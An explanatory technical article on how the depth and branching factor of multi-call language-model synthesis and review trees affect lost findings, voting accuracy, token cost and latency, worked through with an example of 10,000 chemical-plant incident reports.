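# How depth and branching factor affect AI synthesis and review trees

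## What a synthesis tree is and what its shape decides

A language model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, so developers often split larger jobs across many calls. In a *synthesis tree*, the bottom calls each read a small piece of the text, and each call above them merges several outputs from below into one, until a single output remains. A *review tree* has the same form, but its upper calls check or judge the work below them instead of merging it.

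A synthesis tree can be as small as one parent session and one other session it starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can start a subagent, a second model session with its own fresh memory, to work through a pile of material. According to Anthropic's *using claude code session management and 1m context*, only the subagent's final report comes back to the parent session. The guide suggests asking beforehand whether the parent will need the raw output again or just the conclusion. That question is useful for larger trees too, because the parent never sees what the report left out.

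### Three shapes for the same 10,000 reports

Suppose a model has read 10,000 incident files from a chemical company and written a 500-token report on each. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 500 tokens is about 375 English words.) The company wants one answer that explains what is going wrong in its plants and what to fix first.

Each of these reports is a *leaf*. A later call that merges outputs is a *node*, and the last node, which writes the answer, is the *root*. N is the number of leaves, here 10,000. The *branching factor* b is the number of outputs one node takes in, and the *depth* L is the number of merging levels above the leaves. In a uniform tree, every node takes in b outputs, so each added level multiplies the number of leaves by b, and N = b^L.

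If every node also writes 500 tokens, three of the possible trees look like this:

| Shape | b | L | Nodes, from the bottom up | Tokens each node reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| Wide | 100 | 2 | 100, then 1 | 50,000 |
| Narrow | 10 | 4 | 1,000, then 100, 10 and 1 | 5,000 |

In the flat tree, one call reads all 10,000 reports. In the wide tree, a hundred calls each condense a hundred reports, and the root reads the hundred summaries. In the narrow tree, each call reads much less, but a fact from one report must pass through four rewrites to reach the answer. For a given N, choosing either b or L fixes the other, apart from rounding. For example, with b = 50, two levels hold only 2,500 leaves, so 10,000 reports need a third level, with some nodes partly empty.

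Sources use different terms and symbols for these ideas. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use N, b and L as above but call a flat tree a star. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, writes k for the depth and calls b the fan-out. The Greek letter ρ is easy to misread because Liu and colleagues use it for how strongly two models' mistakes coincide, which is the more common meaning, while Rong He uses ρ(b) for the number of findings that one summary carries.

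Working systems are rarely as regular as the table. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system that gives each document its own agent, then merges the agents' findings in batches of up to 750,000 tokens, repeating until one text is left. On the incident reports, it would need at least seven merging calls at the first level, each covering up to 1,500 reports, and then a root call with very little input. *TreeReader* (2025) uses an academic paper's own hierarchy of sections as the tree and writes each summary from the summaries beneath it. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model writes code that calls other models on pieces of a long input, and the tree's shape comes from the prompt. For 1,000 lines of material, the prompt recommends 10 to 20 calls on chunks of 50 to 100 lines and warns against 1,000 calls on single lines.

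A running summary is an alternative to a tree that needs no large reader. The model reads the first report, folds in the second, then the third, and so on. Liu and colleagues call this a chain. Its weakness is that the model rewrites the earliest material at every step, up to 9,999 times in the example. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) merges pairs of text chunks in parallel partly for this reason. In a tree with b = 2, no incident report would go through more than 14 rewrites, since 14 doublings are enough to cover 10,000 leaves.

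### Why a perfect reader would not need a tree

Fourteen rewrites are better than 9,999, and one is better still. Liu and colleagues turn that intuition into a short proposition. Let X stand for all the leaf reports together, Y for the true answer, and Z for whatever text finally reaches the root of some tree. The nodes compute Z from X, possibly with random choices along the way, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Choose any measure of loss, meaning how bad it is to give one answer when another is true. Then:

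lowest expected loss for a decision based on Z ≥ lowest expected loss for a decision based on X

The proof is that someone holding all the reports, X, can imitate the root. For any rule that gets an answer from Z, they could run the whole tree themselves, produce a Z in the same way, and apply the same rule, with the same expected loss. They can also do things the root cannot, such as checking a detail in report 7,312. This is a form of the data processing inequality, the result that processing a message cannot add information about what the message describes.

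The proposition assumes that the tree's random choices carry no information about Y beyond what the leaves hold, and that the nodes work only from what the leaves sent. If a node reopens the original incident file, searches the web or runs a test, it brings in new evidence and the proposition no longer applies. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about chains, which in their model can only weaken a signal unless some step adds new evidence.

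Under the inequality, a tree can still preserve everything the answer needs. If the company only wanted to know how many reports mention a valve failure, each node could pass up a sum, and every shape in the table would give the same total, provided the arithmetic was right. A tree can lose needed details when nobody can say in advance which ones the final answer will depend on, as with "What should we fix first?" Whoever writes a summary at the bottom level then has to guess what will look important at the top.

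So a tree needs some constraint to justify it. The most obvious is the *context window*, W, the most text that one call can handle. If each message is m tokens long, a flat tree works only when N·m ≤ W. A deeper tree needs only b·m ≤ W at each node, so adding levels lets it take more leaves. With W at one million tokens and m at 500, a flat tree can take at most 2,000 reports, while two levels could in principle take four million. Longer messages sharply reduce these limits. If reports and summaries ran to 20,000 tokens each, b could be at most 50, and 10,000 reports would need three levels.

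This limit depends on the model. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens for a selection of well-known models. The window has to hold the model's answer as well as its input, which leaves less room for the input. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input (TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, 2026), enough for 1,844 of the incident reports. The four-million-token window announced in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) would hold just under 8,000. The AI company Mirendil (2026) describes a model, Fern, that holds up to ten million tokens, enough for all 10,000 reports in one call, but in mid-November the company still listed access as coming soon (EconoTimes, *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI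 Research Tools*, 2026). The hard limit rules out the flat tree for this job on most current models, but it would be unwise to design around it as if it were permanent.

Direct reading can fail completely when the input exceeds the limit. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares models that read all the records directly with a method that first condenses the records into a fixed-size summary state. Of its 174 tasks, 80 exceeded a limit of 150,000 tokens, and the direct readers scored zero on all of those. The condensing method got 86.2% of the same 80 tasks right with one model and 98.8% with another. These results show little about how well the direct readers would have done if the records had fit within the limit.

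The other constraint is less strict. The proposition compares the best possible decision rules, but a real model given five million tokens does not apply the best possible rule. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of one model, Jev, dropped from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Long inputs also make each output token more expensive to generate, by a factor of 3.6 to 7 in measurements by Belcak and colleagues.

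Smaller pieces don't necessarily give better answers. A node may read a short input better, but a finding has to survive L readings in a deep tree and only one in a flat tree. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply accuracy falls with input size and on what the leaves contain. For one plausible accuracy curve, Rong He proves that the flat tree delivers the most findings.

### Different findings and repeated answers

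The children of a node may carry *different findings*, all of which the answer needs, as when one incident report describes a cracked weld, another describes a mislabelled drum, and no other report mentions either. They may instead be *repeated answers* to the same question, as when nine calls each read the file on the cracked weld and decide whether the plant should shut down.

When the inputs contain different findings, losses compound with each level of merging. If every merge keeps a given finding with probability 0.9, the finding survives four levels only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the answer needs ten such findings, and each survives independently of the others, the chance of having all ten falls from 35% after one level to 1.5% after four.

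When several calls answer the same question, a majority vote can cancel independent errors. If three calls are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If nine such calls vote in three groups of three, and the three winning answers go to a second vote, the final answer is right 99.8% of the time.

The same 90% at the bottom gets worse with every level in one case and better in the other. The first calculation slightly understates how much narrow trees keep, because it uses 0.9 for every merge, and a call that merges ten reports should drop fewer facts than one that merges a hundred. But ten-way merges have to be a good deal better for the narrow tree to keep more overall. If hundred-way merges keep 81% of findings, two levels of them keep 66%, and four levels of ten-way merges beat that only if each keeps more than 90%.

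The second calculation makes depth look better than it is, because the extra accuracy comes from having more voters, and the levels themselves add nothing. A single flat vote over the same nine calls gives a wrong majority about 9 times in 10,000, against 23 times for the vote in threes, which is a small instance of the inequality in the proposition. The grouped vote does worse because it discards the margin within each group. If five of the nine calls are right, but three of those five sit in one group and the other two are split between the remaining groups, the wrong side wins two groups out of three.

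This gain depends largely on the calls being independent, which is a strong assumption for copies of one model. Liu and colleagues model shared mistakes by having all the children of a node cast one common vote with probability ρ and vote independently otherwise. At ρ = 0.5 the three-way majority is right 93.6% of the time, which halves the gain over a single call. At ρ = 1 the majority is exactly as accurate as a single call.

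Theories of the two cases can seem to contradict each other because they assume different things about the leaves. In Liu and colleagues' model, every leaf estimates the same Y, and deep trees can turn weak votes into a strong decision under some conditions. Rong He's model assumes that every leaf holds something different, so depth can only lose findings. Rong He contrasts agent trees with circuits built from unreliable parts, a subject studied since John von Neumann. The inputs to a gate in those circuits are redundant copies, and this redundancy corrects errors. Rong He argues that agent trees have no such redundancy because the children work on different subtasks. This seems right for a team of research agents but too sweeping for agent trees in general, since the leaves in a tree of voters are all redundant copies.

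Many real tasks, including the incident reports, combine different findings with repeated answers. If 400 reports mention leaking valves, that problem will almost certainly reach the root in any of the three shapes, because losing a few dozen mentions does no harm. The figure of 400 may well be lost, though, unless the nodes keep count. The cracked weld appears only once, so losing that mention loses the finding. A review of medical trials has the same structure when dozens of trials report a drug's main effect and one reports a rare side effect. In code review, reviewers who each take different files gather different findings, while two reviewers on the same file give repeated answers.

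*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a pipeline that separates the two jobs while building a database of healthcare software adoption from web pages. One model call extracts relations from a page, each a different finding with a supporting quote. Another call then answers a question about a single relation without seeing the extractor's quote, which gives a second answer to the same question. The extractor spliced text together more often when it reported more relations, in 6% of quotes when it reported one and 15% when it reported four to seven. The second call may catch a wrong relation, but it can't recover one that the extractor never reported.

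Designers also decide which leaves share a node, and in a mixed task this may matter about as much as b and L. *SPD-RAG* batches the most similar findings first. With the incident files, that would group the valve reports at the bottom of the tree, where they can confirm one another and be merged into a single entry. The cracked weld would be batched with the findings most like it, and its survival would depend on whether the model merging that batch treats it as a separate problem or as another example of the rest.

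## How calls, tokens and waiting time change with shape

A node takes in b outputs and passes on one, so each merge leaves b − 1 fewer outputs to deal with. Getting from N leaves to a single answer means removing N − 1 of them. The number of merging nodes, M, is therefore

M = (N − 1)/(b − 1)

Adding up the levels of a uniform tree gives the same result, since 1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1) = (b^L − 1)/(b − 1).

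Every output except the root's goes to exactly one node above it. The nodes together read N + M − 1 messages, which equals b(N − 1)/(b − 1). For the 10,000 incident reports, at 500 tokens per message, the counts are:

| b | Merging nodes | Messages read | Tokens read | Levels, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,999 | 19,998 | 9,999,000 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 11,110 | 5,555,000 | 4 |
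| 100 | 101 | 10,100 | 5,050,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 (flat) | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 |

Raising b from 2 to 10 saves 8,888 messages, and going from there to a flat tree saves only another 1,110. Above about b = 10, the amount of reading hardly changes, but the number of levels still falls from four to one.

Liu and colleagues count 2m tokens per message, m for the child that writes it and m for the parent that reads it. The total per leaf is about 2m·b/(b − 1) in a tree with branching factor b, compared with 2m in a flat tree. With m = 500, that is 1,111 tokens per leaf at b = 10, 1,010 at b = 100 and 1,000 in the flat tree.

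Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, so counting every token equally somewhat understates the relative cost of narrow trees. If written tokens cost five times as much, the 1,111 summaries in the narrow tree add the equivalent of 2.8 million input tokens, and merging costs 57% more at b = 10 than at b = 100. Even so, merging may be a small part of the total bill. If the original incident files averaged 20,000 tokens, the leaves would read 200 million tokens whatever the shape of the tree above them.

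### How long the answer takes

Nodes on the same level don't need each other's results, so a system can run them all at once, as *SPD-RAG* does. It still has to finish one level before it starts the next. If a node's time is proportional to the number of messages it reads, each level takes time b and there are log_b N levels:

delay ∝ b·log_b N = ln N · (b/ln b)

The derivative of b/ln b is (ln b − 1)/(ln b)², which is zero at b = e, about 2.718. N only multiplies the expression, so it doesn't affect the best b. Among whole numbers, b/ln b is lowest at 3, where it equals 2.73. It is 2.89 at both 2 and 4, 4.34 at 10 and 21.7 at 100. *Iterative MapReduce for Large Scale Machine Learning* (2013) derived the same optimum, e, for trees of computers that combine partial results.

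The advantage of 3 over 2 is so small that rounding up to whole levels can reverse it. Sixteen leaves need four binary levels, for a delay of 8, or three ternary levels, for a delay of 9. *Optimization of Tree Modes for Parallel Hash Functions* (2015) analyzes this effect in trees that compute a digital fingerprint of a file. For inputs that are not exact powers of two, it proves that ternary trees are always faster above 2^27 blocks, about 134 million. Below that, the fastest tree depends on the exact size. For 10,000 leaves, b = 3 gives a delay of 27, while b = 2 and b = 4 both give 28.

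A call to a language model also takes time that has little to do with b, mostly to write the summary. Let t be the time to read one message and s the time for everything else. The delay is then (s + t·b)·log_b N, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b(ln b − 1) = s/t

When s = 0, this gives b = e again. Models read much faster than they write, so suppose that writing a summary takes as long as reading a hundred reports. The best b is then about 38. For 10,000 reports and a whole number of levels, the fastest tree has three levels with b = 22, and takes as long as reading 366 reports one after another. The equivalent figure is 400 for the wide tree (b = 100), 440 for the narrow tree (b = 10) and 927 for b = 3. The ratio of one hundred is only illustrative, but it makes b = 3, the best choice in the simpler model, a poor one.

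Fixed overhead adds latency in working systems. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes a Snowflake database engine that summarises table rows with separate model calls for extracting, combining and summarising. Skipping the incremental merging when the data fitted into one context window cut latency by 86.1%. The size of the overhead depends on where the model runs. *Sema* (2026), a system that answers database queries with model calls, put 16 requests into each prompt. Batching saved time with a remote model because fewer calls meant less network and scheduling delay. It could make queries slower with a local model, whose scheduler was built for many short requests.

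The number of participants does matter in *Hoplite* (2020), which moves data between machines in a tree. Its delay is a fixed latency for each level plus a transfer time proportional to the branching factor. The transfer time counts only once for the whole tree, because a machine can start streaming data upwards before it has received all of it. More participants add levels without adding to the transfer time, so they favour a wider tree. A model that has to read all its inputs before it writes a summary can't stream in this way.

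All these formulas assume that a whole level can run at once. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that scores research papers with at most five calls in parallel. Based on measured call times, it estimates 53.3 seconds for a five-paper project, against 154.8 seconds in sequence. A sixth paper would have to wait for a free worker. On the incident reports, a limit like this changes which tree is fastest. The next table gives the delay in units of the time needed to read one report, ignoring fixed overhead again:

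| b | No limit on parallel calls | 100 at once | 5 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 171 | 3,015 |
| 10 | 40 | 130 | 2,230 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 2,100 |
| 10,000 (flat) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With no limit on the number of workers, b = 3 is the fastest of the four trees. With 100 workers, b = 10 is the fastest, and with five workers it is b = 100. When workers are scarce, most of the delay comes from the total amount of reading, and narrow trees require more of it. Extra workers don't speed up the flat tree because a single call has to read everything.

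The *AgentR* estimate is probably too low, because it uses the average scoring time of 25.4 seconds, and a parallel level lasts as long as its slowest call. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares a stage of three parallel calls to rolling three dice and keeping the highest. The highest of three dice averages 4.96, compared with 3.5 for a single die. The effect is greater in larger levels. If one call in a hundred stalls, and calls stall independently, a level of 100 nodes has a 63% chance of at least one stall. A level of 1,000 nodes, like the first merging level at b = 10, is nearly certain to have one.

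Uneven work has the same effect. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a main agent to hand out research tasks, measures cost along the longest chain of dependent steps and notes that extra subagents don't shorten this chain if one branch is much longer than the rest. *SquidAgent* (2026) defines the time for a parallel layer as the slowest worker's time plus overheads for repeated exploration and for aligning the results. Server load, throttling and retries make these times hard to predict, so *SquidAgent* estimates output tokens instead and runs a layer in parallel only if the estimate is lower for parallel execution.

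### When wide nodes cost more than their share

At a fixed price per token, a node that reads its inputs once costs an amount proportional to the branching factor b. Together the nodes read b(N − 1)/(b − 1) messages. This total falls as b rises, so the flat tree is cheapest if all N inputs fit in one node. *Iterative MapReduce* reaches the same conclusion for its computers, because a smaller branching factor only adds merging work. When the merging happens inside a loop, however, it finds that the cheapest branching factor is e. The N machines that produced the inputs sit idle until the tree finishes but must still be paid for, so the cost depends on the delay.

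*Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) also favours large calls. A semantic join uses a model to find matching rows in two tables, and the paper proves that filling each call up to its token limit minimises cost. That limit can be the most the model accepts, or a lower figure above which its accuracy is too poor.

Narrower trees can be cheaper when a node is an agent that works in many rounds, because each round sends the accumulated context back to the model. If the context grows by one message per round, b rounds read 1 + 2 + … + b messages, or roughly b²/2. More generally, let a node cost v·b^a, where v is the cost of handling one message and a is greater than 1. The total for the tree is

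(N − 1)·v·b^a/(b − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives a(b − 1) = b, and hence

b = a/(a − 1)

The best b is 2 when a = 2, 3 when a = 1.5 and 11 when a = 1.1. It grows without limit as a approaches 1, which is consistent with the flat tree being best when each node reads its inputs only once.

Rong He fitted an exponent of 1.392 to the token bills of production coding agents, which would put the optimum at about 3.6. Each delegation also has an overhead c, for the instructions sent down and the summary sent back, and Rong He charges

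M·v·b^a + (M − 1)·c

with v at 4,194 characters and c at 7,694. Fewer nodes mean fewer delegations, so the overhead favours wider trees. The best b now satisfies b^(a−1)·[a(b − 1) − b] = c/v, which gives about 5.9. The minimum is quite shallow nearby. For the 10,000 reports, b = 10 costs about 6% more than the optimum, b = 100 about 2.2 times as much and the flat tree about 13 times as much. This model ignores waiting time and output tokens.

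It also doesn't apply to every merging node. If a call receives a hundred summaries in one prompt and writes one answer, it has no earlier rounds to reread, so its exponent is close to 1 at ordinary token prices. The same 10,000 reports could therefore justify b = 6 if each node is a research agent, and a much larger b if each node is a single call.

### A theorem that favours two

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, state that the cheapest number of pieces is k = 2, where k is the branching factor. Their system, λ-RLM, is a stricter version of the Recursive Language Models described earlier. It uses a fixed planner instead of code that the model writes as it goes. The planner splits the input into k pieces and keeps splitting until each piece is at most τ tokens long. The model reads those pieces, and for most types of task ordinary code merges the results, for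 example by adding up counts.

The theorem assumes that a model call costs a fixed amount for its output plus an amount proportional to its input, and that merging k results costs c·k. For an input of n tokens, with C as the cost of a call on a full-sized piece, the proof uses this bound:

total cost ≤ k·(n/τ)·C + c·k·(k·n/τ − 1)/(k − 1)

The k in the first term allows for rounding. An input slightly too long for one number of levels needs another full level, and may then be split into nearly k times as many pieces as necessary. A small k limits that waste, and the right-hand side is lowest at k = 2. If merging by code adds practically nothing to the total, c is zero and only the rounding allowance is left.

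So the theorem gives the k with the lowest upper bound on cost, which may not be the k with the lowest cost. If n/τ is an exact power of k, there is no rounding and the leaves cost the same for every such k. Merging 64 leaves then costs 126c at k = 2, 84c at k = 4, 72c at k = 8 and 64c at k = 64, so the two-way split costs the most.

The planner in the same paper starts with k at the square root of n times the input price divided by c, rather than at 2, then raises k if the predicted accuracy misses a target. In the worked example, it cuts 131,000 tokens into five pieces, and the whole run costs $0.17 for six model calls, one of them to identify the type of task.

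In one test of λ-RLM with an eight-billion-parameter model, merging with the model instead of code raised the time from 62 to 108 seconds, because every level then needed another model call. The theorem is therefore weak support for two-way merging in a synthesis tree, where a model has to read and rewrite everything that passes through.

### Searching a tree instead of building one

*Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at b = e, but for searching a finished tree of summaries. An agent works from the top down to find the leaves relevant to a question. If it keeps the w most promising entries at each level, it looks at w·b entries per level and L·w·b across all L levels. For a given number of leaves, this total is proportional to b/ln b, the same expression as for the delay, and is smallest at b = e. The calculation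 assumes that the tree is balanced, every node takes the same amount of work and nothing is cached.

Search and parallel merging give the same formula because both times add up along one path from one end of the tree to the other, and wide nodes slow every step. Token use is summed over every node in the tree, and wider nodes mean fewer of them. Rereading adds tokens at wide nodes, so the best width for agents falls in between. These optima can all be right for the same 10,000 reports. With w = 1, a search goes through 27 entries when b = 3 and 200 when b = 100, but building the tree takes about 5,000 merges when b = 3 and 101 when b = 100. The narrow tree makes more sense if it will be used for thousands of searches.

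Talebirad and colleagues give one limit on the branching factor b that depends on accuracy. If the text describing the branches carries at most B bits of information about which branch is right, and the search may choose wrongly with probability at most ε, then b is at most 2^((B+1)/(1−ε)). With two bits and a 10% error rate, the limit is about ten branches.

Apart from this cap and the accuracy check in λ-RLM's planner, the calculations don't include what the nodes write, so the optima would be the same whatever the merges returned. Choosing b = 3 for speed would send each incident report through nine merges instead of the wide tree's two, and each merge could lose findings.

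## The theory of carrying many different findings to the top

Suppose again that every leaf holds a different finding, and let s be the chance that a merge keeps a given finding, however many inputs the node has. The *yield* of a tree is the expected number of leaf findings that reach the root. For a tree with N leaves and L merging levels, it is N·s^L. With s = 0.9, the 10,000 incident reports yield 9,000 findings in the flat tree, 8,100 in the wide tree and 6,561 in the narrow one. A binary tree with 14 levels yields about 2,290.

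Williamson (1967) applied the same arithmetic to companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He assumed that subordinates carry out only a fraction of what a manager intends. Control then weakens with every layer of management, which limits how large a firm can usefully grow.

Whether findings tend to survive together affects the chance of keeping a complete set, but not the yield, which is an average. In *H-Mem+*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study memory systems that retrieve facts from past conversations, but one of their results applies to any tree. The chance of having every item an answer needs is at most the chance of having the least likely one, and if the items survive independently, it equals the product of their separate chances. The earlier figure of 1.5% for ten findings surviving four levels applies when they survive independently. If the ten always survive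 or disappear together, the chance is 66%.

Findings also differ in how easily a summary drops them. Suppose half of them are prominent and survive every merge, while the other half are obscure and survive each merge with probability 0.8. A single merge keeps 90% of findings on average. After four levels, 70% of all findings remain, slightly more than the 66% that a constant s = 0.9 predicts, but only 41% of the obscure ones do. A constant s fitted to the average therefore overstates the total loss and hides the higher loss of obscure findings like the cracked weld.

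### What follows from information theory alone

Talebirad and colleagues show, without assuming any particular s, that entropy, the amount of information needed to specify a level's text, strictly decreases from each level to the next if merging is deterministic and different inputs sometimes produce the same summary. The data processing inequality also holds from each level to the next if the summaries were written without knowledge of the question.

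The argument doesn't hold when nodes are given the question before they summarise, or when the memory changes as people use it. Talebirad and colleagues regard the second case as the main open problem for their theory. Random word choice also complicates the argument, because it can add entropy to a summary without adding facts. Giving nodes the question is often useful because it helps them select what to keep, but it can't restore a fact that a summary further down has dropped.

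The same paper has a bound that explains why a good general summary can fail on a narrow question. Let S be the share of a group's information that its summary preserves, and let q be the information the group holds about the question, as a share of all its information. The summary preserves at least

1 − (1 − S)/q

of what the question needs. With S = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the guarantee is 50%. With q = 0.05, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing, because the 10% that the summary left out could include everything relevant.

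Zeng and colleagues bound the loss per level for a narrower quantity, the information that an item's group label gives about which item it is. If all items are equally likely, moving from a layer with N₂ entries to a coarser one with N₁ retains at most log N₁/log N₂ of the information that identifies an item. In the wide tree, knowing which of the hundred first-level summaries covers a report gives half the information needed to identify it. Zeng and colleagues state that the bound doesn't limit the semantic content of the text. It would be the same whether a summary mentioned all hundred of its reports or none of them. They also state that they have not established their conditions for free-form summaries written by a language model.

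### Yield when retention depends on width

Rong He counts findings directly and lets retention depend on the branching factor. A finding that arrives at a node with b inputs survives into the node's output with probability r(b), so

yield = sum over all leaves of the product of r(b) at every node from that leaf up to and including the root

This formula also covers irregular trees. For example, a root might have two inputs, a leaf and a node that merges three leaves. If r(b) = 1/b, the leaf just below the root survives with probability 1/2, and each of the other three survives with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The yield is 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.

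Rong He proves that the yield is exactly one for every tree when r(b) = 1/b, so a thousand agents in any arrangement would deliver as much as a single agent. A walk that starts at the root and picks one input at random at each node shows why. The chance of ending at a particular leaf is the product of 1/b along the path, which is also that leaf's chance of survival. The walk has to end at some leaf, so these chances add up to one.

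It helps to write c(b) = b·r(b), the average number of a node's inputs that its output carries. The theorem covers the case c(b) = 1. For a uniform tree, the general formula becomes

yield = N·r(b)^L = c(b)^L

Now suppose that retention falls as a power of the number of inputs, r(b) = C·b^(−δ). The constant C is the chance that a node keeps its only input, and δ sets how quickly extra inputs crowd each other out. Substituting this into the formula and using N = b^L gives

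yield = N·C^L·(b^L)^(−δ) = C^L·N^(1−δ)

The factor N^(1−δ) is the same for every tree shape, so the tree's design affects the yield only through C^L. C can't exceed 1, because a node with one finding can't pass on more than one. Extra levels therefore never increase the yield, and if C is below 1, the flat tree has the highest yield.

Narrower nodes don't offset the losses in a deep tree, because the crowding penalty applies at every node a finding passes through. With δ = 0.34, a node with ten inputs has a penalty factor of 0.457, which is much milder than 0.209 for a node with a hundred. But a finding passes through four nodes in the narrow tree and two in the wide one, so the combined penalty factor is the same in both, at about 0.044 (0.457^4 and 0.209^2). With C = 0.57 and δ = 0.34, Rong He's rounded estimates from agent traces, the expected yield from 10,000 findings is 249 in the flat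 tree, 142 in the wide tree and 46 in the narrow one.

This also holds when the branching factor varies between levels. If the widths of the levels multiply to N, their crowding penalties multiply to N^(−δ), so all two-level trees with the same N have the same yield. When a context window rules out the flat tree, the best choice under the power law is the tree with the fewest levels that will fit. Twenty groups of five hundred yield as much as a hundred groups of a hundred, so the choice between them can depend on cost or speed.

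### When a middle width is best

A power law starts losing findings as soon as a node has any input at all. A real model might keep nearly everything from a handful of summaries and get worse only beyond that. To handle such cases, Rong He rewrites the yield for a fixed N. A uniform tree has L = ln N/ln b levels, so

yield = c(b)^L = N^β, where β = ln c(b)/ln b

The best branching factor b is the one with the highest β. On a graph of ln c(b) against ln b, β is the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve, so the best b is where the steepest such line touches the curve. If nodes keep every finding up to some width and then degrade, every b in that lossless range has the same yield. The largest b in the range is best because it needs the fewest levels, which leaves fewer places to introduce an error.

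The table shows an example with invented retention values. Nodes lose little up to b = 10 and deteriorate quickly after that.

| b | Invented r(b) | Levels | Share of findings that survive | Yield from 10,000 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 14 | 75% | 7,536 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 4 | 81% | 8,145 | 0.978 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 3 | 73% | 7,290 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2 | 36% | 3,600 | 0.889 |
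| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 200 | 0.575 |

The binary tree loses the least in each merge but has too many merges, and the flat tree loses nearly everything in its one merge. Ten is the best of these widths, and *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found the best recall at the root with ten inputs per node. But if r(2) were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the binary tree would keep 87% and do best. Using this rule to choose between narrow trees therefore requires measuring retention to within about half a percentage point.

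How retention declines matters as much as where it starts to decline. Rong He tried a gradual curve, r(b) = 1/(1 + b/12), expecting the best width to be 12, but it turned out to be 3. A node loses half its findings at b = 12 and a fifth at b = 3. By the formula, about 1,540 of 10,000 findings reach the top at b = 3, compared with 766 at b = 12 and 12 in the flat tree. Wide nodes are better only if retention stays high and then drops sharply.

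These figures depend on the assumption that when a node keeps a summary, it keeps every finding inside that summary. This is how the root at b = 3 can carry 1,540 findings under the gradual curve, even though no node's output carries more than 12 of its inputs. The assumption could be reasonable if the limit of 12 comes from how many separate inputs an AI model can attend to, and if outputs can grow longer towards the root. If the limit comes from the length of the output, the root can carry no more than 12 findings in any tree, and the apparent benefit of depth disappears.

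The invented example has the same problem. At 25 tokens per finding, a list of 8,145 findings takes about 200,000 tokens, and a 500-token answer has room for only 20. The model fits a tree whose outputs can grow longer, or a task in which most leaves have nothing worth reporting. Rong He acknowledges a related weakness, that the calculation uses the same C and δ at every level even though a subagent's whole report is a different kind of thing from a single search result.

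### The case for depth

If extra levels lose findings, a designer needs another reason to add them, and Rong He finds one in the root agent's context. In a system of research agents, the root's working memory lasts for the whole task, while a subagent's disappears when it finishes. Rong He argues that a mistake in the root's memory is therefore permanent, unlike one in a subagent's.

Let ε be the probability that an item entering the root's context is wrong. The root of a uniform tree takes in b = N^(1/L) items, so the chance that none of them is wrong is

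(1 − ε)^(N^(1/L))

Rong He multiplies this by the yield and looks for the depth with the highest product. The next table shows this calculation for 10,000 findings and ε = 0.02, with the same C and δ as before.

| L | Items the root takes in | Yield | Chance that none is wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 249 | about 10^(−88) | practically 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 142 | 13% | 19 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 81 | 65% | 52 |
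| 4 | 10 | 46 | 82% | 38 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 26 | 88% | 23 |

Three levels are best. The calculus gives the same answer. Taking the logarithm of the product, setting its derivative with respect to L to zero and using ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε leads to

ε·N^(1/L)·ln N/L² = ln(1/C)

The right-hand side is 0.56. The left-hand side is 4.61 at L = 2 and 0.44 at L = 3, and the two sides are equal at L = 2.86. If parents write instructions for their children, a child may also misunderstand its instructions. Rong He accounts for this with an extra factor of μ^(L−1), where μ is the chance that a child understands its instructions. With the paper's estimate of μ = 0.94, the solution is 2.80, which still rounds to three.

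The best depth grows very slowly with the size of the task. At ε = 0.02, it is two levels for a hundred findings and nine for 10^16. It also barely depends on C, unless summaries lose so little that an extra level adds almost no loss.

### What happens if mistakes travel upwards

The formula gives every item the root reads the same chance ε of being wrong, whether the item is a single report or a summary of 464 reports. The following test of this assumption does not come from Rong He's paper or any other source. Suppose 2% of the leaf reports are wrong (ε = 0.02) and the mistake in a wrong report always passes into the summary above it. In a two-level tree, a first-level summary is free of mistakes with probability (1 − ε)^b. The root reads b such summaries, so its input is free of mistakes with probability (1 − ε)^(b·b), which is (1 − ε)^N. Any other depth gives the same result, so depth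 no longer makes the root's input more likely to be free of mistakes, but it still loses findings.

More generally, let p be the chance that a wrong item survives a merge. An item must survive L − 1 merges to reach the root's input, so the expected number of wrong items there is ε·N·p^(L−1). Rong He's formula implies ε·b, which matches when p = 1/b. In the three-level tree, this p is 4.6%, compared with a 20% chance that a correct finding survives a merge under the power law. For the formula to hold, lower nodes would therefore have to be more than four times as likely to pass on a correct finding as a wrong one.

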